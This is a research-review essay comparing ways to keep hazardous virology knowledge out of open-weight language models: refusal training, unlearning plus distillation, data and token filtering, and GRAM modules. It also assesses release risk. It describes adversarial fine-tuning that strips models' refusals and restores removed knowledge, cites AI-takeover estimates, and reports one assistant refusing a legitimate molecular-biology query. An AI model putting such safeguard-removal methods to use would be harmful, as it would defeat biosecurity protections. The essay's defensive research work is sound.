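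Roger's argument applies even more strongly to a teacher that refuses. When the teacher writes the training text, a refusal keeps an answer out of the data, just as a filter does. Foote's reply is also much weaker here, because a student trained only on text does not learn from the teacher's output probabilities. The developer could therefore use the original teacher and filter out hazardous prompts and answers. A refusing teacher is worth using only if it catches hazardous material that the filter misses. That seems plausible, since the teacher is usually a much larger model than the filter, but nobody seems to have compared students made in these two ways.

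### Labelling and early correction

Lee first defended distillation by arguing that the unlearning step before it needs labels for less than 0.01% of the data. Roger answered that one could train a classifier on an equally small labelled sample and use it to label the rest.

The evidence since then mostly supports Roger. Rathi and Radford trained their classifier for medical text on 8.2 million tokens, about 0.02% of the roughly 36 billion that a model of their largest size would normally train on. Other AI models produced the labels, so little human work was needed. EleutherAI's filter also took little compute.

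A classifier trained this way makes mistakes, however. When Rathi and Radford added errors to accurate labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by setting the classifier to remove more text, but the model then lost some general ability. Lee and colleagues found with the WMDP documents that unlearning also depends on good labels.

Lee also defended the method on the grounds of timing. A developer that filters data has to predict which documents will teach a harmful ability, and it learns whether it was right only after training the model. Unlearning starts with a trained model, so the developer can observe its behaviour, suppress what is harmful, retest and repeat until satisfied, and only then distil. Lee therefore saw the method mainly as a way to respond to a problem that has already appeared.

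Roger doubted that these tests would show enough. Unlearning is often shallow, so a teacher model might stop helping with weapons but still predict virology papers accurately, and the student learns from those predictions. The developer would have to check the predictions directly, which Roger thought would reveal about as much as checking whether a classifier recognises the same papers.

When the teacher writes the training text, the developer can correct problems more easily before training the student. It can search the finished text, run a better filter over it and delete whole topics. These steps don't show what the student will infer from the remaining text, but a small trial student could give some warning. A developer that filters existing documents can do all of this too, so distillation's advantage over filtering is modest.

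### The dispute over cost

Roger was also disappointed by UNDO, which damages a copy of the unlearned model and repairs it by distillation. UNDO took about 30% of the compute for full training to get about 50% of the robustness of data filtering. He had hoped to get nearly all of that robustness with about 1% of the pretraining compute. If the 30% refers to training steps, running the teacher raises the total compute to about 40%.

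Lee agreed that this took a lot of compute but pointed out that developers previously had no way to get part of the robustness for part of the compute. Roger thought few developers would want a partly robust model, since it still takes a lot of compute to make and is fairly easy to retrain. He conceded that a developer could usefully run UNDO with about 10% of the full compute as a rehearsal, to find problems before committing to a complete distillation.

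The team's best reply was that many developers distil their models anyway, so they would need only a little extra compute, for the unlearning that comes first. The team also warned that the percentages are not exact, because companies may have faster ways to distil and a smaller student might take less compute. It was surprised that full distillation took about as much compute as retraining. One guess was that the original models had trained too briefly, which made retraining appear to need little compute. Another was that distillation would have been faster at a temperature other than 1, though Busbridge and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that.

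The reply is less convincing for a teacher that refuses. According to the team, developers usually distil a model before post-training, partly so that they can change the post-training later without distilling again. Refusal is normally trained during post-training. The teacher also usually scores existing documents, which gives it no chance to refuse. To follow the proposal, a company would have to train the refusals earlier than usual and have the teacher write a large share of the training text. A company that already trains its small models on text written by larger ones would have to change much less.

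### Filtering individual tokens

Data filtering has also improved since that discussion. A filter that judges whole documents must keep or discard an entire article on growing vegetables that contains one sentence about food poisoning. If it keeps many such articles, the model learns about food poisoning piece by piece. If it discards them, the model loses a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford avoid this choice by filtering individual tokens.

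Researchers tested two ways of filtering medical tokens during training. In loss masking, the model reads the tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. This keeps out more medical content but leaves gaps in the text.

They measured the effect of filtering by how much compute a model trained on unfiltered text would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered model does. For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, it would need about 1/30 of the filtered model's compute to match document filtering and less than 1/7,000 to match token removal. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

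The 7,000-fold slowdown compares how efficiently two models learned the subject during pretraining. It doesn't measure how much more training someone would need to restore the knowledge. In retraining, the advantage over RMU was only the factor of 13 mentioned earlier.

Other tests suggest that the models really had lost medical ability. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and token-filtered models were about ten times less likely to answer common health questions correctly. They did slightly worse in biology and about as well as before in other subjects. A developer would want this pattern for virology. However, the models were small, and medicine is a much larger subject than hazardous virology, with far more text to learn from.

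A model that lacks dangerous knowledge may still need to refuse, since a confident wrong answer about a medicine or a virus can do harm. Rathi and Radford therefore trained their models to refuse health questions and answer other requests. The token-removal model refused twice as many new health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other requests. The document-filtered model refused other requests almost as often as health questions. A distilled student might behave like either model, so its developer would have to test its refusals separately from its knowledge.

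Rathi and Radford caution that the trend towards more effective filtering may reverse in very capable models, which might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses or from documents a search tool supplies.

### Training against the subject

Roger also suggested in the discussion that developers could use unlearning during pretraining. The developer would train the model to predict hazardous passages badly, instead of skipping them. Another participant recalled that this had damaged models' general ability when researchers tried it.

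Glarou and Jaggi have since tested a similar method, DETER. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then added one training step after every 50 ordinary ones to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table gives the results for models with about a billion parameters. Recovery means predicting medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does.

| Method | Tokens of medical text needed to recover |
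|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with DETER | 2.09 million |

The feared damage was small. The model predicted general text almost as well as an unfiltered model, though it did somewhat worse on biology questions than a model with document filtering alone. The advantage in the table appears mostly early in retraining, because after longer retraining the DETER and token-filtered models did about equally well on medical questions. Two million tokens is also only about twenty books' worth of text. Still, DETER needed 20 times as much retraining as document filtering alone, so a distilled student that only matches a filtered model may no longer be the hardest kind to retrain.

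### GRAM: a removable module

Filtering produces one model with one set of abilities, so a company that wants a public model without virology and a private one for vetted researchers has to train two. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to get both from one training run, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). AE Studio, an AI company, developed GRAM in collaboration with Anthropic. Foote and Alex Cloud worked on both GRAM and the distillation paper.

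Each layer of a language model contains a large block of artificial neurons that processes the text one token at a time. GRAM keeps this block as a core and adds a small module beside it for each sensitive subject. The output of the layer is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in),

where h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the core and each other Eᵢ is a module. The switch mᵢ is 1 when a module is on and 0 when it is off. Training then works as follows:

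1. On general text, the core learns in the usual way. Occasionally a randomly chosen module is on too, so that the core learns to work with or without it.
2. On virology text, the core and the virology module are both on, so the model can use its general knowledge of language and biology to make predictions. The module always learns from the text. The rest of the model learns from it only some of the time.
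3. After training, the developer deletes the virology module to make the public model, and keeps a complete copy for approved users.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen while the model trains on virology, but in the main test with real data, they were frozen for only about half of the virology batches as a deliberate compromise. In tests on children's stories, freezing them every time gave the cleanest removal but made the model worse at everything else, while never freezing them let much of the removed subject spread into them.

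Roland and colleagues report most results as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.8 means the model predicts a given kind of text as well as an ordinary model did 80% of the way through its training. A good method keeps the ratio near 1 for permitted subjects and lowers it for removed ones. The table shows the results for a 26-million-parameter model and children's stories sorted by topic.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
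|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM and filtering give almost the same results, while retraining nearly undoes the unlearning. The ratios for removed topics stay high because stories about those topics, such as aliens, share most of their words and grammar with other stories.

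The more realistic test used models with 800 million parameters and four removable subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each model trained on about 16 billion tokens of general text, 40 million tokens from virology papers and similar amounts for the other three subjects. Switching each module on or off gave one GRAM model 16 configurations, and it again came close to separately filtered models. Roland and colleagues then repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and performance on the removed subjects fell further behind as the models grew.

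These are the largest tests of any method here that lets a developer remove a subject after training, but they have some important weaknesses:

- Roland and colleagues sorted text by its source. They don't describe removing virology from the general web text, so the core could still learn some of the subject there. The tests show that GRAM can isolate what a model learns from a set of papers, which is easier than isolating everything it knows about viruses.
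- The retraining test used about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 600 times less than EleutherAI used. The amount was also the same for every model size. Larger models may therefore seem more resistant partly because the retraining was smaller compared with their original training.
- They trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model did unexpectedly well at virology with its module on, which they attribute to a change in how they ran the training.
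- All the results measure how well the models predict text. Nobody tested the models on the VCT or WMDP-Bio, or checked whether later chatbot training would spread the removed knowledge back into the core.

Roland and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They add that GRAM would be complicated to use in a commercial training run, and that abilities that overlap heavily may be impossible to separate by any method. Anthropic says it hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

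GRAM's advantage over filtering is clearest when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues tested this with 400-million-parameter models by hiding the labels of half the training data. The compute ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. They suspect that once a module starts to specialise, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. But the filtered model in this test trained on all the unlabelled text. Roger's approach would have used the labelled half to train a classifier for the rest, and the result doesn't show whether GRAM would beat that.

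GRAM is less useful for a single open release. Its fivefold saving over filtering comes from producing five versions of a model, and a developer with one public and one private version would save about half. Roland and colleagues also got similar results with a simpler method, training a model on filtered data and then adding the sensitive subjects with LoRA. GRAM was better mainly when several subjects were switched on at once.

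### Choosing between the methods

A developer that hasn't yet trained its large model can keep virology out of the public model by filtering the data or using GRAM. Distillation makes more sense for a company that already has a capable model with virology knowledge and wants to release a smaller one. Even then, distillation has to do better than training the small model on filtered documents, which avoids the risk of virology leaking from a teacher.

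The strongest reason to distil is probably to pass on skills that are hard to learn from documents, such as the reasoning that a large model acquires through reinforcement learning. The student could still start from a filtered model, as suggested earlier. The company could also use a GRAM model with its virology module deleted as the teacher. That teacher should have much less virology knowledge to pass on, so soft labels would be safer, but nobody seems to have tried this.

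The table compares the methods using the studies described so far. Its entry for how well data filtering resists retraining is disputed. Rosati and colleagues found that the advantage of EleutherAI's filtered model could disappear in short retraining runs, and they doubt that missing information explains the advantage.

| Method | Labelling | Compute | General ability | Resistance to retraining | Largest scale tested |
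|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | example prompts and replies, about 10,000 for the ETH model | a short fine-tuning run | little loss in maths; effect on nearby biology unclear | low | the largest commercial models |
| Unlearning only | under 0.01% of the data in Lee's tests | a short fine-tuning run | small to moderate loss, depending on the method | low | 2 billion parameters with MaxEnt and RMU |
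| Refusal, then distillation | prompts to refuse and to answer, plus a filter for the outputs | training the student and running the teacher; total untested | untested | untested | untested |
| Unlearning, then distillation | under 0.01% of the data | 60–80% of the steps for retraining with UNDO at its strongest | mostly recovered in small models; MMLU 4.88% lower in the WMDP test | close to filtering in small models; better than unlearning alone in the WMDP test | 300 million parameters from random weights; 2 billion with UNDO |
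| Data filtering | a small labelled sample, then a classifier for all the data | full training, plus under 1% for EleutherAI's filter | little loss | more than 10 times that of earlier safeguards in EleutherAI's test; 1.5 to 13 times that of RMU in Rathi and Radford's | 6.9 billion parameters for documents; 1.8 billion for tokens |
| GRAM | labels for the training data; still worked with half of them missing | about the same as one ordinary training run | little loss in predicting text; benchmarks untested | close to filtering against a small amount of retraining; more untested | 5 billion parameters |

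## Whether one safer release lowers the risk

Even if a developer uses the best of these methods and produces a capable student that knows almost no virology, publishing it might do little for public safety, because anyone who wants help with a dangerous virus can download a different model. Whether the fifth premise holds depends on what other developers have already released and on how much harm an open model with virology knowledge would do.

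### Greenblatt's estimate

In his June 2025 essay on open releases, Greenblatt estimated that harm for models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He expects that publishing such models would lead to about 100,000 more deaths a year than if all of them stayed closed behind good safeguards. Most of those expected deaths come from a small chance of an enormous disaster. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and Greenblatt thinks open models at this level would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like it by somewhat more than 0.1%.

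An extra 0.1% annual chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people amounts to 30,000 expected deaths a year. The extra chance would have to be about 0.33% for pandemics of that size to cause 100,000 expected deaths a year. Greenblatt calls the estimate quite uncertain and says it depends heavily on how many bioterrorists are at least slightly competent. As he understands it, experts in the field would give similar numbers.

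At $1 million to $10 million per life, the deaths would cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large. To match that cost, open weights would have to raise GDP by 0.1% to 1% compared with selling access to the same model.

Greenblatt still thinks such releases are probably worth it, because he believes they lower the risk of AI takeover by enough to outweigh the deaths from pandemics. He puts the chance that AI systems eventually take control from humans at roughly 30%, and expects perhaps 20% of people to die from AI takeover and other causes. In his view, open models lower the risk because researchers outside the big companies can retrain them and study their internals, and because the public can see what AI can do.

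The result depends mostly on the size of that later risk. Twenty percent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion, so reducing the expected toll by one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 lives. Greenblatt doesn't make this calculation, and nobody could measure an effect that small. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely could accept his pandemic estimate and reach the opposite conclusion. Greenblatt himself says the tradeoff probably wouldn't be worth it if he expected people to handle future risks well.

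He won't campaign for these releases, since they would lead to many deaths for an uncertain benefit, and he considers publishing such a model a unilateral and aggressive act by a company. He also thinks people who worry mainly about takeover shouldn't campaign against them, because he thinks they would be opposing something useful and would have to fight the many supporters of open models. He would rather press companies to keep their safety commitments, test their models properly and at least filter out virology. His view would change for models that greatly speed up AI research, can survive and copy themselves without human help, or can significantly speed up the development of biological weapons.

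The distillation proposal fits this argument well because researchers who study how a model might deceive its users rarely need it to know virology. A student model without that knowledge would keep most of the benefit Greenblatt hopes for and avoid much of the harm. People who disagree about AI takeover could therefore still agree on the release.

### Objections to the estimate

One commenter on the essay thought 0.1% was too low. Another pointed out that terrorists already have many cheap ways to do great damage without a biological weapon and hardly ever use them. Greenblatt agreed that the small number of would-be bioterrorists reduces the risk substantially. But he doubted that anyone could confidently rule out any slightly competent attempt, and he worried that a well-publicised attack would inspire others.

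A third commenter questioned the benefits, writing that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and worked mostly with models of 8 or 32 billion parameters. A company could therefore publish its best small model and keep the large one closed. Removing virology, or even all biology, from the small model would also lose the company few customers, because customers prefer the large model and use small ones more often for maths and programming. Someone replied that researchers do use a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and will probably move to larger ones.

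The third comment is a good argument for a small student without virology. The commenter also expected small models to become dangerous only a little later than large ones, and the gap between them is now narrow, at least on benchmarks. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of Meta's model card, compares three small models with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

| Model | Parameters | VCT | WMDP-Bio |
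|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 27 billion | 33.7% | 84.8% |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 37.0% | 86.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 43.5% | 85.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 48.0% | 89.1% |

All three small models beat the experts' average of 22.1%. Size still matters, but more for practical troubleshooting than for theory. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* found that WMDP-Bio scores rose with size across older Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. But Kimi K3 has more than 90 times as many parameters as Muse Glimmer and scores less than three points higher on that test. Muse Glimmer runs on a home computer with a good graphics card.

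### What developers do now

Few developers of open models have described safeguards that would survive retraining. For *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, though some did so in only a sentence or two, and some meant only the examples used in later fine-tuning. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Only OpenAI reported testing its model after adversarial fine-tuning, which means retraining it to be as harmful as possible. Casper and colleagues caution that developers may have taken precautions they did not report.

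The picture for newer models is patchy. The table covers five open releases for which at least some of the answers are public.

| Model | Distilled from a larger model | Hazardous biology removed | Tested after adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss | unclear | partly | yes |
| Inkling | unclear | unclear | yes |
| Muse Glimmer | yes | none mentioned on the model card | none mentioned on the model card |
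| Gemma 4 | unclear | filtered for "safety"; biology not specified | unclear |
| Kimi K3 | unclear | undisclosed at launch | unclear |

Thinking Machines, the American company behind Inkling, fine-tuned the model to find its worst-case abilities and had four outside organisations test it. One of them, FAR.AI, covered chemical, biological and other weapons as well as cybersecurity. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) concludes that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company is interested in whether choosing the training data could keep dangerous specialist knowledge out of a model, but calls this an active research question rather than an established solution.

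Gemma 4's origins are hard to determine. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) states that Gemma 4 is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, but it could still be a new model trained by distillation. NVIDIA lists filtering for child abuse material, sensitive data, quality and safety, but this filtering may or may not cover virology.

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 without disclosing its training data or methods, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Moonshot has since published a technical report with the weights. Government agencies have tested the model's hacking skills, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations. The survey by Casper and colleagues covers models released by October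 2025, so it doesn't cover what Moonshot, DeepSeek and Mistral did for Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large 4.

Muse Glimmer comes closest to the proposal in outline. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* reports that Meta trained it on Muse Spark's outputs, and Meta describes a closed Muse Spark model's refusal of hazardous chemistry and biology requests as state of the art. Muse Glimmer's knowledge of virology doesn't refute the proposal, because Meta may have used a version of the teacher without those refusals, and the student could have learned virology directly from the public material in its training data. The model card lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for safe behaviour, but no step meant to limit what the model knows.

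### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI's test of GPT-oss gives the most detailed public account of what a determined user could do with an open model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, expert data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They retrained the larger GPT-oss model to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible on biology tasks using a web browser. They then compared it with three other open models and a version of o3 that didn't refuse.

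The retrained model almost never refused, and it lost no general ability. On OpenAI's biology tests, it scored one point above o3 on one measure and below o3 on the rest. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four tests run by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to what open models could do in biology.

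OpenAI's safety advisers decided that even the retrained model fell short of the company's "High" danger level, the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near GPT-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain those other models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them and overestimated how far GPT-oss advanced beyond them.

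The study also suggests that partly filtering the training data may do little to limit what a model learns about biology. OpenAI had filtered GPT-oss's training data for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. To test whether this mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut. After they removed the refusals from both, the two did about equally well at biology. A model trained on half as many papers about a subject can still learn it. EleutherAI removed nearly all of the material it was targeting and got a much larger effect, although its models were far weaker.

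OpenAI's comparison was reassuring in 2025 because an open model retrained to be harmful only matched o3. It was less reassuring a year later, when several open models scored above 50% on the text-only VCT without such retraining.

OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines all compared their releases with the open models already available. Each may have been right that its model added little. But if every new model scores two points higher than the last and its developer calls the difference marginal, ten releases raise the best open model's score by twenty points. A student model that lacked virology knowledge would not contribute to this increase, and its developer wouldn't have to argue that earlier releases had already created the risk.

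### When a similar model is already available

Greenblatt's figure compares a world that has dangerous open models with one that has none. A developer deciding about a single release needs a different comparison. A rough formula for the deaths it avoids by leaving virology out is

deaths avoided ≈ H × T × s,

where H is the yearly toll once open models reach a given level of ability, T is the number of years until someone else publishes a comparable model with the virology left in, and s is the share of the harm that leaving it out prevents. Take Greenblatt's 100,000 for H, four months for T, and a half for s. The result is about 17,000. If a comparable model is already available, T is zero and the direct benefit disappears.

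Open language models trailed the best closed ones by about four months over the first five months of 2026, according to an Epoch AI measurement cited by Kili Technology, a data company. In March, *The Open-Weight Problem* (Kim, 2026) put the average gap at roughly three months. These figures describe general ability. The gap in virology may be different, and it may also be closing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biology and no distinct jump over earlier models. If the best closed models stop pulling ahead on these tests, open models will catch up sooner.

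Even four months is too long an estimate for most distilled students. That gap applies to an open model that matches the best closed ones, and a student smaller than its teacher will usually be weaker than that. By the time a company has trained and tested the student, another developer may well have published an equally capable model. Leaving out virology prevents the most harm when the student would be the first open model to reach a new level of capability, which is also when a company is most likely to hesitate to publish at all.

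A small student model with expert-level virology would add a risk that a giant open model doesn't, because people could run it privately on their own hardware. Almost nobody can do that with Kimi K3. Most people would use it through a hosting company, which could keep records of their questions. But Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 are already about as small and as knowledgeable as Muse Glimmer.

A user can easily switch models when one refuses a question. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes an informal test in which a researcher and a colleague, the molecular biologist Joshua Quick, asked several models to research a technique used in diagnosing infections. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered, and Quick graded their best answers at 85%, against 75% for Claude Opus 5. The comparison cost $4.59. One question and one grader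 are too few to rank the models, but the refusal didn't keep the researchers from getting an answer. Someone with bad intentions could switch just as easily, so the safer model's popularity among ordinary users would offer no protection against that person.

A careful release could add to the risk. The student would learn the teacher's reasoning and programming skills. If those skills made it better than any existing open model at working through documents its user supplies, it might be more useful to an attacker than a weaker model that knows some virology. Removing virology knowledge would also not reduce the risk of hacking. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. A student distilled from a model like that would need a separate assessment for cybersecurity.

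### A laboratory trial with novices

H might also be much lower than Greenblatt thinks. The best evidence is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete hands-on tasks related to producing a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet.

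The models made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that four people with AI completed them, compared with five without it. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said the models often quickly gave plausible but wrong answers.

So few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out a sizeable effect. The success rate was 5.2% among the 77 people in the AI group and 6.6% among the 76 in the other group. A rough 95% range for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, and a gain of 6 points would nearly double the success rate. The trial does suggest that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks. It provides little evidence about people who already have some training, who might make better use of the same advice.

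Newer models might do better. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one task. Participants had to choose materials and a method, which requires only a computer, and then do the work by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people as choosing the right materials, but only 12 of them finished the task, so a lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle.

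The notebooks, however, show that many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt, so the success rate in the laboratory may have been 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes behind these failures and handle badly worded questions better. The researchers expect that future trials could find a larger effect. Still, more than half of the people with a workable plan failed in the laboratory, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with newer models.

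This complicates the case for withholding virology. Choosing materials and a method for such a task draws largely on ordinary molecular biology, much of which the teacher would pass on. A student distilled from a 2026 model might therefore give good advice at the step where the older models failed. It would help less with problems that require experience with a particular virus.

The VCT results show a similar gap between how well models score alone and how well people score when using them. Hindustan Times reports a study by the American company Scale AI in which novices using language models scored 28% on the test. The latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%.

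### The case for a careful release

Compared with publishing nothing, the main benefit of releasing a virology-free student is that a company that would otherwise keep its model closed could give outside researchers a model to retrain and examine internally. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. It is less clear how much another release would add, since researchers already have capable open models. The student would be most useful if it had behaviours of its closed teacher that other open models lack, such as a new way of reasoning. Greenblatt notes that companies could also provide much of this benefit by giving researchers better access to closed models.

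The release could also influence other companies. A developer can now claim that removing hazardous biology would ruin its model or cost too much. A competitive student model without virology would make that claim hard to defend, and customers or governments could ask why other open models still include the subject. Greenblatt isn't persuaded by arguments from precedent, but he was discussing campaigns against open releases, which he thinks would use up political goodwill for little gain. A company can set an example without such a campaign. It is uncertain whether competitors would follow, particularly those in countries where nobody is pressing them to.

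The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, has suggested a stronger incentive in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. American companies would get legal permission to cooperate on security if they published capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. These models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to their developers' trade secrets. The institute concedes that the range of models that meet all three conditions may be narrow. Leaving out virology could widen it by making more capable models safe enough, but publishing them would also give competitors more to copy.

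Casper and colleagues say that no standard procedure exists for testing open models after tampering, and independent evaluators would need one. Without it, they warn, developers may optimise for tests that superficial safeguards can pass. The first company to publish a virology-free student could report its scores before and after retraining, with and without search, next to those of an ordinary model of the same size. Other developers, including those who filter data instead, could then run the same comparisons.

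Measures outside the models protect against all of them, including those people have already downloaded. Greenblatt asked for better screening of DNA orders. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* lists a report in *Science* that the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts gave tempered praise. If the rules work, they lower H for every open model. They also reduce what a developer gains by leaving virology out, though a company can't count on every country to adopt them.

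Thinking Machines recommends releasing a model in stages, with monitored access and fine-tuning on the company's own servers before the weights go public. During that period, outside biologists could try to restore the virology knowledge missing from the student model, and the company could still withdraw the model if they succeeded too easily. OpenAI has no way of recalling downloaded copies of GPT-oss, whose weights are already public. The model had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it.
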